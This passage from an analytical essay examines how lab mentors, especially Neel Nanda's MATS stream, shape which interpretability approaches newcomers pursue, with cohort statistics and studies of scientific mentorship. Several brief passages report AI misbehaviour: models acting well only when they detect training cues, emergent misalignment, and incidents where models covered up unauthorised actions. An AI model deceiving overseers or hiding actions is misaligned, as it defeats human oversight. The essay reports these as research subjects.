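The invented field had fixed odds that everyone knew. Real researchers have to learn which approach is better, and they learn partly from each other. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Each simulated scientist chooses between two methods with unknown success rates, and starts with a random opinion of each. In every round they test the method they currently think is better, share the results with the people they are connected to, and update their opinions. After $s$ successes in $m$ tests, a scientist's estimate of a method's success rate is

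$$\frac{a + s}{a + b + m}$$

where $a$ and $b$ represent the opinion they started with, as if they had already seen $a$ successes and $b$ failures.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees everyone's results with groups in which each person sees fewer, such as a ring where people hear only from their two neighbours. The fully connected groups reached agreement faster but settled on the worse method more often.

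This happens because people stop testing a method once they think it is worse. In the simulations, the methods differed by only a tenth of a percentage point, while chance typically moves the result of 1,000 tests by about 1.6 points, so a run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone sees those results, they may all drop the method, and then no new results appear that could correct the mistake. In a ring, people further away haven't seen the bad results and keep testing. Overrating a method does less lasting damage, because people keep using it and discover their mistake.

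Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria cause them, but a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. Researchers largely dropped the idea until the early 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that it was right.

Stubbornness, like limited communication, can keep a method alive. When Zollman gave his scientists very strong initial opinions, the well-connected groups did well because stubborn people kept testing the unpopular method long enough to gather good evidence. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected did badly because they disagreed for too long. Interpretability has had some stubborn people too, such as Gao, Bau and the researchers who produced the recent results on neurons.

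Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later reran models of this kind with many different settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that less connected groups were noticeably more accurate only when learning was very hard, with few scientists, few tests per round and almost no difference between the methods. Otherwise, the more connected groups were about as accurate and reached their answers sooner. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that telling real scientists to communicate less is poor advice.

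It isn't clear which side of the line interpretability is on. Choosing between whole research agendas seems hard, because decisive results are few and each takes months or years. Choosing between particular methods is often easier, as the comparison of SAEs with linear probes showed.

These models also don't match the complaint about deference, because Zollman's scientists share data and then each make up their own mind. A newcomer who picks a problem from a mentor's list is relying on the mentor's conclusion, often without having seen the results behind it. If fifty newcomers do this, the problem gets fifty more researchers but no new judgement about whether it is the right one to work on. So the models give newcomers no reason to talk to their mentors less, but they leave out this drawback of following a mentor's verdict.

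### What a field gains from concentration

People who work on the same thing can share tools. The invented example assumed that the first few people on an approach achieve the most, which is false if an approach needs a critical mass to build software, train models and collect data before anyone gets results. To see the effect, replace $1 - e^{-n/30}$ in both formulas with a curve that starts slowly:

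$$1 - e^{-(n/60)^2}$$

Now the 60/40 split gives a chance of only 0.49, while putting everyone on A gives 0.56. So whether a field should spread its researchers across approaches depends on how many people an approach needs before it starts to make progress. In interpretability, that number probably varies a lot. One person can study a small circuit, but building tools for frontier models takes a team and a lot of computing power.

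Concentration also makes it easier for researchers to check each other's work. Dozens of them took up SAEs after 2023, and within about two years several groups had exposed weaknesses in the method. A method with only a few users might have kept its reputation longer. Close ties also speed up the checking. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere, so waiting for a conference to review a paper loses valuable time. But friends who share assumptions may miss the same mistakes. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

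The reader who defended great individuals against Hendrycks had a point that also applies to mentors. If research taste is rare and takes years to learn, a few mentors who have it may do more for newcomers than many who don't. Spreading fellows across weaker mentors just for variety could mean worse research on every approach. But the invented example, in its original form, suggests a limit to this argument. Mentors can improve how people pursue an approach but not whether it is right, so even perfect mentoring couldn't raise the chance of success above 0.6 with all 100 people on A. An ordinary 60/40 split already gives 0.74. The ideal would be several excellent mentors who disagree with each other.

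A programme can also give fellows someone besides their mentor to turn to. In 2023, MATS kept its support staff separate from evaluation, so that fellows could raise problems they wouldn't take to their mentor. It also taught them to survey the literature and notice gaps. This should help a fellow who has doubts about a project, though the mentor usually still sets the agenda.

Finally, people may leave a wrong approach sooner when its leaders publicly give up on it. Hendrycks, Casper and Segerie had all criticised interpretability by 2023. Another researcher commented under the announcement that they had argued for a similar change of direction almost a year earlier, but admitted struggling to make the case concrete. Nanda's team could describe its own failed bets in detail, and readers had reason to believe people who were arguing against their own earlier work. Without prominent figures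 in the field, researchers might have taken longer to learn the same lesson, with each group quietly giving up by itself.

The same reach makes it more likely that too many researchers will switch to the next approach, because leaders who persuade people to leave one approach usually also recommend another. Leaders could reduce this risk by saying roughly how many people they think should follow them and updating the number as people move. Google DeepMind's team gave reasons for its advice and named the beliefs it depends on, but didn't give a number.

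## How much of the intake lab mentors supply

The danger of overshooting depends on how many newcomers get their first research problems from people at labs. MATS has published enough about its cohorts to make a rough estimate possible. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda alone supervised about a third of the programme's interpretability fellows. His share of all fellows has since halved, but his share of the interpretability fellows has probably fallen less.

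### Interpretability's share of MATS

MATS had 63 fellows in the winter of 2023-24. Ryan Kidd wrote in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 44% of their research was on interpretability, more than twice as much as on any other subject. Another 18% was on evaluating and demonstrating what models can do, and 17% was on oversight and control, which means supervising models and limiting the harm an untrustworthy one could do.

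Interpretability of some kind featured in 52% of the talks that fellows gave at the end of the programme, and mechanistic interpretability featured in 37%. The 52% may be higher than Kidd's figure because a talk can feature interpretability without being mainly about it.

MATS thought this was too much. It wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that the fellows' work would still be useful if some agendas failed. Each cohort also had about 60 people, equivalent to 12% of the roughly 500 technical researchers that MATS estimated were in the field. MATS feared it might unintentionally steer the whole field if too many mentors did the same style of research.

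MATS planned to give mechanistic interpretability a smaller share of mentors and places, and evaluations, oversight and control a larger one. It also planned to set up an advisory board of senior people in AI safety, who would help choose mentors and make MATS answerable to more people. Until then, the programme's executives had reviewed mentor candidates themselves. They considered how much an agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what experts they trusted thought of it, and whether it was worth exploring because it might change how the field thinks. It is unclear whether MATS created the board or, if it did, whose selection as a mentor the board affected.

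MATS planned for interpretability to fall to 35% of fellows' research in summer 2024, and for oversight and control to rise to 27%. But the cohort also grew to about 90 fellows, so if MATS kept to its plan, the number working on interpretability rose slightly, from about 28 to about 31. One of the mentors counted 11 people working on mechanistic interpretability among the 39 mentors listed for that summer, compared with about 8 of 23 the winter before.

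MATS could choose only among people willing to mentor. In summer 2023 it approached seven researchers in AI governance and strategy, and only one was interested. It later contacted 25 more and heard from seven. Interpretability had no such shortage, since it was still the most popular subject among applicants and potential mentors.

Kidd had explained the fellows' interest in jobs at frontier labs partly by their research subjects, in which the labs have leading teams. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, thought MATS had more control over this than it acknowledged, because it selects both the mentors and the fellows and so has a lot of influence over which subjects they care about.

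By summer 2026, interpretability no longer had the most streams in the empirical track. According to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, eight of 34 empirical streams worked on it, while 13 worked on control and oversight and 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. One stream counts towards both interpretability and control. The analysis leaves out Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately, and three others that had dropped out. With Nanda's included, interpretability had nine of 35 streams, or 26%. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier 44%, which measured research across the whole programme. The change is in the direction MATS wanted, though other subjects may also have grown for other reasons.

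Applicants were still interested in interpretability. Its eight streams attracted 604 people, nearly as many as the 627 who applied to the 13 control and oversight streams. Mentors ranked 6.8% of the interpretability applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 9.4% of the control and oversight applicants. Interpretability therefore seems to have become scarcer at MATS mainly because of mentors rather than applicants.

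Mathematical ability made a large difference to who got ranked. MATS estimated how each of an applicant's scores affected their odds, and for the interpretability streams the coefficient for mathematics was 1.16 per standard deviation. An applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics, with the same scores otherwise, therefore had about three times the odds:

$$e^{1.16} \approx 3.2$$

In the other two large groups of streams, mathematics helped little or not at all. The estimate is based on at most 41 successful applicants, so the exact figure could easily be wrong. But if it is roughly right, mentors who disagree about what interpretability is for may still be training people with similar backgrounds.

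### The weight of one stream

A mentor who was evidently Nanda commented under the retrospective that counting mentors isn't very informative, because some have far more fellows than others. He had ten that winter. MATS confirms this, reporting that ten of the 30 people he admitted to his training phase went on to the research phase. So he supervised 10 of the 63 fellows, or 16%.

To find his share of the interpretability fellows, let $m$ be the number of fellows he had, $N$ the size of the cohort and $s$ the fraction of the cohort working on interpretability:

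$$\text{share} = \frac{m}{N \times s} = \frac{10}{63 \times 0.44} \approx 0.36$$

This assumes that every fellow's research counts equally, whatever the subject. If we use the figures from the final talks instead of Kidd's 44%, the share is 31% for all interpretability and 43% for mechanistic interpretability alone. By any of these measures, one person at one lab was supervising about a third or more of the programme's interpretability newcomers.

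MATS knew it was giving Nanda an unusually large group. It was short of money that winter, so its executives allocated places by how much one more fellow would add under each mentor. They might give an experienced mentor four fellows before a less experienced one got any. They gave Nanda ten, even though they thought a new mentor's first fellow could be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

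Nanda's share of the programme then fell. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki, and he took eight people into the in-person phase. For summer 2026 he planned to take about eight again, in a cohort of 120. The interpretability share is unavailable for these two cohorts, so the last column of the table shows a range that assumes 25% to 35% of fellows worked on interpretability.

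| Cohort | All fellows | Nanda's fellows | Share of cohort | Share of interpretability fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 10 | 16% | about 36% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 8 | 8% | 23–33% (assumed range) |
| Summer 2026, as planned | 120 | about 8 | 7% | 19–27% (assumed range) |

The summer 2026 rankings allow a rough check. Mentors in the eight other interpretability streams ranked 41 people. If all 41 had received places, Nanda's eight would have been 16% of the total. If only half had, the share would have been 28%. Counting any fellows who study a model's internals in streams that MATS classifies under another subject would lower both figures.

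Nanda's stream has probably fallen from about a third of the interpretability fellows to roughly a fifth or a quarter. He still takes nearly seven times as many fellows as the average for the programme's 100 mentors, which is 1.2. Over the programme's history, his 50 to 60 fellows make up 8% to 10% of the 631 alumni.

These figures leave out people who did only his online phase. In winter 2023–24 another 14 people sat in on the training, knowing that they couldn't continue to the research phase. They brought the number who did at least part of the training to 44, in a season when MATS had 63 fellows in total. For summer 2026 he planned about 32 places in the online phase, equivalent to more than a quarter of that summer's MATS cohort. Counting only the eight therefore leaves out most of the people he reaches. But five weeks of largely self-directed work presumably shape a person less than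 twelve weeks with a mentor, so the two groups shouldn't be added together as if they were the same.

### Other mentors at the labs

Kidd's replies to readers make it possible to estimate how many fellows had a lab mentor of any kind in winter 2023–24. Mentors had scored their fellows on how strongly they were motivated by reducing the risks of AI. Of the 85% of fellows who scored six out of ten or more, 27% had a mentor at a frontier lab. Of the remaining 15%, 63% did. Together that makes:

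$$0.85 \times 27\% + 0.15 \times 63\% \approx 32\%$$

Across all subjects, therefore, about a third of the cohort, or some 20 people, worked with someone at a lab. Ten of them worked with Nanda. The labs' share must have been higher in interpretability, because Nanda alone mentored about 36% of the people working on it.

The labs are still well represented. At least three current mentors at Anthropic list interpretability among their areas: Arthur Conmy, who used to be at Google DeepMind; Trenton Bricken, who according to MATS also works on AI control and on why models become misaligned; and Roger Grosse. Grosse is also an associate professor, according to MATS's *Roger Grosse*, so a count of university mentors could include him too. Google DeepMind has at least one interpretability mentor, Nanda, and had at least two while Conmy was there.

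Counting mentors by employer can mislead. Conmy's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic changed each lab's count by one, but apparently changed little about the research on offer. For someone worried about concentration, the number of independent judgements behind the streams matters more, and while Conmy worked in Nanda's team, their two streams represented closer to one independent judgement than two.

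Anthropic's pooled stream lets fellows choose from many more people's ideas than a stream with one mentor does, though many of those people work at labs. For summer 2026, MATS told applicants that the programme would begin with a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations proposed projects. Fellows would then have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and whoever had proposed a project would normally become its main mentor. Fellows could also propose their own projects. The subjects included interpretability, control, security and model welfare.

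Anthropic also trains newcomers outside MATS. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) quotes an estimate, from a guide for people entering the field, that Anthropic's Fellows programme accepts around 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. That would be about 32 places, four times the size of Nanda's in-person group. Not all of them are in interpretability. One project that Anthropic describes didn't require looking inside a model. Fellows found that a model can pass on a preference for owls to another model through training data made up only of number sequences, provided the two models started out the same.

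### What a tally of projects can show

Newcomers can also start in programmes other than MATS. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) compares the projects and streams offered by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg had been applying for short research jobs, mostly without success in AI safety, and had read many mentors' pages in the process. He took the projects and streams from the four programmes' public lists and labelled each with its research themes. He regards every project as a senior researcher's bet, and wanted to see which themes the field was backing when it trained new people.

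Public listings are a good way to see what newcomers are being offered, and they cover many mentors who have nothing to do with the labs. They are less suited to measuring anyone's influence, because a plain count would treat Nanda's stream with eight full-time fellows the same as a part-time SPAR project with one student. The listings also describe what mentors offered before the work began, and fellows often change direction once they see results.

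Project labels also complicate the count. SPAR had 137 projects in spring 2026 and gave some of them several themes. One project, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, was tagged with alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. It aimed to find the internal signs of deception and power-seeking in a model and use them to stop harmful behaviour. That is close to what Nanda's team calls pragmatic interpretability, although the mentors work at a university. A tally by theme would group this project with an attempt to reverse-engineer a whole network, so interpretability's share could stay steady even if the work itself changed completely.

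### Routes outside the labs

Some of the most ambitious work open to newcomers is inside MATS itself. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Jacob Hilton works, takes MATS fellows with strong mathematics to help develop a systematic, theoretically grounded way to explain how networks behave. Fellows work in its Berkeley office and see their mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three. They spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with others or learning about their research. A small organisation can't give many people that much attention, but this stream lets a beginner pursue something close to the older aim of interpretability without a mentor from a frontier lab.

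MATS now also has a residency for researchers with their own long-term agenda. It lasts from six months to two years, pays between $155,000 and $285,000 a year, and takes up to 30 people a year. Its advisers come from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and government institutes. The residency would suit someone whose idea needs much longer than twelve weeks to test, but its 30 places cover all of AI safety, and most newcomers don't have the agenda they need to apply.

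Other fellowships offer less interpretability mentorship. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists Stefan Heimersheim, of the nonprofit FAR AI, as the programme's mentor for mechanistic interpretability in one round. Other mentors in that round covered AI control, biosecurity and law, and another came from Google DeepMind. Most fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, and 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. The extensions give some fellows time to develop an idea further, although Heimersheim could supervise only a few.

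The Iliad programme is another possible route for people who want to work on theory, and one of its fellows wrote *Slouching Towards Interpretability*. LASR Labs puts people into small teams for 13 weeks to work on concrete threats from AI, so its projects seem closer to the pragmatic approach. LASR also has a link to the lab mentors, since Joseph Bloom mentored there after being one of Nanda's fellows.

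ARENA's course is easier to use without a mentor, because the full curriculum is public and anyone can work through it alone. The course lasts four to five weeks and pays for admitted students' travel, housing and meals. It doesn't commit students to anyone's research agenda, but they still need somewhere to do research afterwards.

Larkin quotes acceptance rates of about 3–10% for selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones, so many people will apply to several and take whichever place they get. For them, how places are distributed matters more than their opinion of the pivot.

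University groups can give students more time. A doctorate usually takes four years or more, long enough to pursue a question that produces nothing useful in the first year. David Bau's group is one such group, although only some of its curiosity-driven work aims to explain a network completely. Because students stay for years, there are fewer openings for new ones, so even a large group is unlikely to admit as many people in a year as Nanda takes through one round of his online phase.

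Companies and nonprofits add a few more options. In 2024 Nanda wrote that outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, people mostly did mechanistic interpretability at Apollo Research and in university groups. Goodfire has since become a centre for ambitious work, including Cammarata's essay and the neuron measurements that followed it. A MATS fellow from summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. These organisations let people continue reverse-engineering, but anyone who needs to be employable before joining has to learn the basics elsewhere, quite possibly from a lab mentor.

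### Figures that would settle the matter

MATS could answer most of the open questions with one table listing every fellow since 2021, with their cohort, their mentor, the mentor's employer at the time and a sentence about the project. MATS places each fellow in a stream, so it should already have nearly all of this. The table would replace the assumed ranges for 2025 and 2026 with actual shares and show whether the planned cut to 35% happened.

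A public dataset of more than 600 former fellows from several programmes is a start. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* includes over 200 MATS profiles, about a third of the alumni that MATS counts. One project it suggests is finding out which fellowships lead to jobs at which labs. Adding each person's mentor to the data would allow the same analysis for individual streams.

Somebody would also have to sort the interpretability projects into ambitious, pragmatic and neither. Two people should do this separately, without knowing who the mentor was, so that they don't call a project pragmatic just because Nanda supervised it. The date the fellow chose the problem would be more useful than the date of the paper.

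The number of people who complete Nanda's application task would show how many his list of problems reaches beyond the 32 or so he admits to the online phase. To estimate lab mentors' share of the field's intake, researchers would also need to know how many people start interpretability each year in doctoral groups, nonprofits and companies such as Goodfire. If that number is in the hundreds, a stream of eight is a small part of the intake, however large it looks within MATS. If it is a few dozen, the choices of three or four lab mentors could noticeably change the skills of the next group of interpretability researchers.

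## Whether fellows keep their mentors' priorities, and what caused the shift

Lab mentors' research priorities matter less if fellows abandon them soon after the programme ends. MATS is too young for anyone to have followed its fellows through whole careers, but researchers have studied the careers of tens of thousands of other scientists. Those studies suggest that a mentor's influence can last for years, although the most successful scientists don't simply continue their mentor's work.

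### Mentors and careers in other sciences

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists, most of them in neuroscience. Each had one mentor during a doctorate and another during a postdoc, the temporary research job that often follows. About 60% never trained a student or postdoc of their own, and Liénard and colleagues counted them as not having continued in academic research.

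They also measured how similar people's research was. They counted the words in the abstracts of each person's papers, condensed the counts into a list of 400 numbers, and compared two people's lists $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Two people who write about the same topics score close to 1. The researchers excluded papers that a mentor and trainee wrote together, because those would automatically have made the two look alike.

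Trainees were more likely to continue if their work resembled that of both their doctoral and postdoc mentors, and the two mentors' work differed. The postdoc mentor seemed to matter more. For each additional person a postdoc mentor trained per decade, the trainee's odds of finding an independent position were 8.9% higher. Similarity to the postdoc mentor predicted success even more strongly when the researchers included papers published after the training. This is consistent with a lasting influence, but it is weaker evidence because people who leave research also stop publishing.

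In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and about 1.17 million papers. Mentorship was associated with a two- to fourfold rise in the chance of winning a prize, joining the US National Academy of Sciences or becoming a star, compared with matched scientists. But Ma and colleagues found that protégés did their best work when they left their mentor's topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor.

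The two studies measure different kinds of success. Work that resembles a mentor's may help someone stay in research, while original work may make them famous later. A fellow who needs a reference within months therefore has a reason to do work like the mentor's at first, even if original work would be better in the long run.

In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) followed over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring parts of physics and chemistry. Doctoral students with several supervisors went on to supervise more students than those with one. But when the supervisors came from very different fields, their students were more likely to have either many students of their own or none. Wuestman and colleagues think that combining unrelated expertise often fails but occasionally produces something really new.

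Senior scientists can also influence a field by discouraging others from entering it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They identified the narrow subfields in which each star had recently published and matched them with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. Then they compared how the number of papers changed:

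$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{star died}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{star lived}}$$

Subtracting the change in the matched subfields removes whatever would probably have happened anyway.

After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. The increase averaged 8.6% in an earlier version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues. Many of these other scientists came from different fields and built on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They had apparently stayed out because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Even after the death, fewer outsiders entered if the star's collaborators were close-knit or the subfield relied on a narrow set of techniques. Azoulay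 and colleagues concluded that stars "hold on to their exalted position a bit too long".

Nanda has left one topic but is still in the field and still recruiting. The closest parallel is with ambitious reverse-engineering, which lost a prominent supporter in December 2025 and may have become more open to newcomers with different ideas. But Nick Cammarata, whose essay revived interest in it in 2026, was not an outsider. He had worked on the original evidence at OpenAI. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently from life scientists.

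### How far a fellowship compares

A MATS fellowship lasts twelve weeks, or about 15 months with the longest extension, which is much shorter than the training in these studies. In Liénard and colleagues' data, the average postdoc lasted 4.1 years by 2015 and followed years of doctoral work. They found no systematic link between length of training and success, but everyone in their sample had trained for a long time, so the finding is weak evidence about a twelve-week fellowship.

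Changing topics is also easier in interpretability than in biology. A biologist may depend on a laboratory that took years to build, whereas an interpretability researcher can start on a new question with an open model and some rented computing power. Google DeepMind's whole team changed direction in about a year. A mentor's influence on what fellows study should therefore fade faster than it does in biology. Habits such as trying the simplest method first may last longer, because they are useful on any topic.

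If later mentors matter more, as they did for the life scientists, a fellow's first manager may have more influence than the MATS mentor. Fellows who join their mentor's team are under the same influence during the fellowship and in the job that follows.

Many fellows seem to want to work at frontier labs. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows which organisations should come to a careers fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the top three. MATS said this was mainly because the labs had leading teams in the fellows' own subjects. It said fellows generally liked the idea of working at a government safety institute or an organisation that tests models, but would rather continue their current research, which was perhaps unsurprising because MATS had selected them so heavily for it. Akash, the commenter who had raised the subject, suspected that people also choose the labs' topics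 because they want to work at the labs. A fellow who is still doing interpretability three years later may therefore be doing so because of the mentor, the employer or an interest that predates both.

### Thirty-five papers

Nanda's publications roughly indicate what his fellows were learning to work on. The *Nanda, Neel* entry in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning research, lists 46 publications from 2022 to 2026, many of them workshop and conference versions of the same study. Counting each study once, in the year it first appears, leaves 36. The table excludes an early paper on imitation learning and classifies the other 35 based on their titles.

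| Year | SAEs and similar tools | Safety-relevant behaviour | Other interpretability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 2025 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| 2026 (one conference) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The behaviour column covers refusals, invented facts, written reasoning, awareness of tests and the effects of fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The last column includes work on neurons, small networks and methods for tracing circuits.

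Papers about SAEs went from none in 2023 to about half of the total in 2024 and 2025, and then disappeared. Five papers is a small number, but if each had the same 7-in-13 chance of being about SAEs as in 2025, the probability of seeing none would be

$$\left(\frac{6}{13}\right)^5 \approx 0.02$$

This overstates the case somewhat, because colleagues' papers aren't independent of each other. All five 2026 papers appeared at ICLR, which had a submission deadline in September 2025, so the December announcement can't have caused the change.

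The list only approximates Nanda's stream, because it includes work by his own team at Google DeepMind and the survey by Sharkey and colleagues, for which MATS credits just one fellow. Some titles could go in more than one column. For example, the study of whether models recognise people and things is in the behaviour column, although the fellows who did it used SAEs. Moving it would change the 2025 figures to eight and three.

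### Where the co-authors went

The 2025 paper that introduced SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, shows how far researchers' priorities can diverge after they work on the same project. Its 15 authors included Arthur Conmy, Joseph Bloom, Callum McDougall, Curt Tigges and Kola Ayonrinde, with Nanda as last author.

Conmy is now at Anthropic, and Bloom leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. McDougall helped write the announcement of the pivot. Ayonrinde led the Anthropic Fellows project that improved the J-lens. None of the four simply continued working on SAEs.

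Tigges took a more ambitious route than pragmatic interpretability, although he had also worked with Nanda on how language models represent sentiment and on whether SAEs find the true basic units of a model. In November 2026 he was at Goodfire and was first author of a study in which he and his colleagues argue that researchers can interpret neurons directly. He had previously spent years on tools meant to replace neurons as the unit of study.

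Others changed direction along with Nanda. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai was first author of a paper with him that reverse-engineered how small networks learn operations such as composing permutations, which is among the most ambitious kinds of interpretability work. Two years later, Chughtai was one of the eight people who wrote the announcement. Another was Josh Engels, a former fellow who had co-written one of the main papers comparing SAEs with simpler probes.

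Helena Casademunt stayed closer to one subject. As a MATS fellow she worked on controlling what models learn from fine-tuning, and by 2026 she had co-written another paper with Nanda, on the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. This is some evidence that fellows can stay with a topic after the fellowship ends, but since Nanda was still a co-author, it doesn't show what she would choose without him.

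These people are easy to trace because they kept publishing. Fellows who went into policy, engineering or another field don't appear in lists of interpretability papers, so this small group probably makes a mentor's influence look more lasting than it is.

### Fellows' projects behind the pivot

Influence also runs from fellows to mentors. Google DeepMind illustrates its pragmatic approach largely with projects that its researchers supervised at MATS.

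Casademunt worked on one of these with Caden Juang. Training data sometimes contains a misleading clue that nobody can remove. For instance, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. For the proxy task, every training example contained such a clue, and the fellows had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They tried several methods that failed, including one that removed the unwanted concept from the adjustments made during training. In the end they removed it from the activations instead. If $h$ is an activation arrow and $d$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of the concept, the calculation is

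$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

The term $h \cdot d$ measures how far $h$ points in the direction of the concept, and subtracting that part leaves $h$ with no component in that direction. The model then has to fit the data in some other way. The method can prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

Another project was Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's hybrid, in which a base model wrote the answer and a reasoning model told it when to go back over its work. The idea came from a simple measurement. For each word of a reasoning model's output, they compared the probabilities that the reasoning model ($p_R$) and the base model ($p_B$) gave to every possible next token $t$:

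$$D = \sum_t p_R(t)\,\log\frac{p_R(t)}{p_B(t)}$$

If the two models agree, $D$ is zero, so its few large values showed the fellows where to look.

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make things up when, by accident, they found features that seemed to be active only if the model could recall facts about the person or thing in question. Other features seemed to be active only if it couldn't. Steering with either kind of feature could change whether a model answered, making it invent an answer when it would normally have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

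The work on recognising things and the work on removing concepts both appeared at conferences or workshops in the first half of 2025, well before the announcement, so Nanda's team had these results when it decided what to recommend. At Anthropic, Christina Lu, one of Jack Lindsey's MATS fellows, led the study of the "assistant" character that Google DeepMind uses as an example of successful exploration.

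Nanda supervised these projects and had probably helped to choose them, so they tested ideas he already considered promising and don't show that the fellows caused the pivot. Google DeepMind also calls its accounts "stylised", and it picked examples that had worked. But two of Nanda's former MATS fellows, Engels and Conmy, did help to make the case for the pivot, because they co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement with him. All seven of his co-authors on the announcement had written papers with him before.

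### Shared evidence

People can also change direction together because they have seen the same results. Interpretability researchers were publicly discussing the faults of SAEs well before December 2025. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with an SAE's approximation usually made it only about as good at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

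Many people had missed this because the increase in prediction error looked small. Error falls slowly as developers add computing power $C$, roughly following

$$L = L_\infty + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. With $\alpha = 0.15$, an illustrative value, a 40% rise in the removable part of the error is equivalent to dividing the computing power by

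$$1.4^{1/0.15} \approx 9$$

Leo Gao of OpenAI largely agreed with Bushnaq. Nanda thought the claim seemed true, though he found the conversion to computing power difficult and guessed that SAEs could still be useful. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced its pragmatic approach, and within days Gao published his case for understanding networks completely. The evidence against SAEs can explain why both were dissatisfied with them, but not why they chose such different alternatives.

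University researchers were also asking for practical tests. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that the field should judge research partly by what it enables people to do. Eleven of the 12 authors work at universities or academic institutes, and the other works at Google DeepMind. They score research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. In a checklist, they ask researchers to start from a concrete problem, use realistic models and beat standard methods such as prompting, much as Nanda's team does.

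Orgad and colleagues cite the December announcement, but they also cite critics from 2020 and 2023. They also drew on a workshop on actionable interpretability held several months before the announcement, at the 2025 meeting of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. For 21.8% of the papers submitted, at least one reviewer complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. The demand for practical results was therefore not confined to people who follow Nanda.

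Orgad and colleagues say exploratory work is essential to the field. They object to the incentives, because a paper can get published for a new method that nobody has used for anything.

### Why Anthropic's team changed

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. In his update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says the team did so because the company now needs to understand misaligned behaviour after it happens, catch it during training and use, and predict how future training will affect a model's values.

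Because newer models write down less of their reasoning, the team wants to improve and deploy monitors that read activations directly. It also investigates incidents, including attempts by models to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act. The results have to be clear enough to publish, as they were for an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

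The team still studies how training generalises in the basic science it continues to do, but it now examines models' thinking at several levels of abstraction rather than only by breaking networks into parts. Some of this work can also be useful in practice. For example, a tool such as the J-lens may help researchers understand how a model reasons and reveal steps it didn't write down.

These reasons concern new models and new incidents, not Google DeepMind's example. That is only weak evidence against imitation, because people seldom say they copied someone when they explain a decision. Lindsey's team had also influenced Google DeepMind, whose announcement gave the team's Sonnet 4.5 audit as its first example. The two groups had been learning from each other since before either announced a change.

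Fellows at Anthropic have meanwhile continued to work on subjects that Nanda's team considers overcrowded. In June 2026, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson reported on a new type of SAE from a project in the company's Fellows programme. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons came from the same programme. So the announcement didn't end this research, even at Anthropic, whose own team was becoming more practical.

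New evidence can also make people more ambitious. Cammarata went back to an early image model where researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer. After ordinary design improvements that kept the model size and training data the same, he could easily interpret 99–100% of that layer's neurons. If results like this hold up, some researchers may return to reverse-engineering because of what they have read, whatever their former mentors think.

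Both explanations could be right, but about different people. Senior researchers such as Nanda and Lindsey have seen the experiments, so they may have changed direction because of that shared evidence. Newcomers may have followed the field's leaders, because a beginner with 12 hours to choose a problem mostly sees the mentor's list.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

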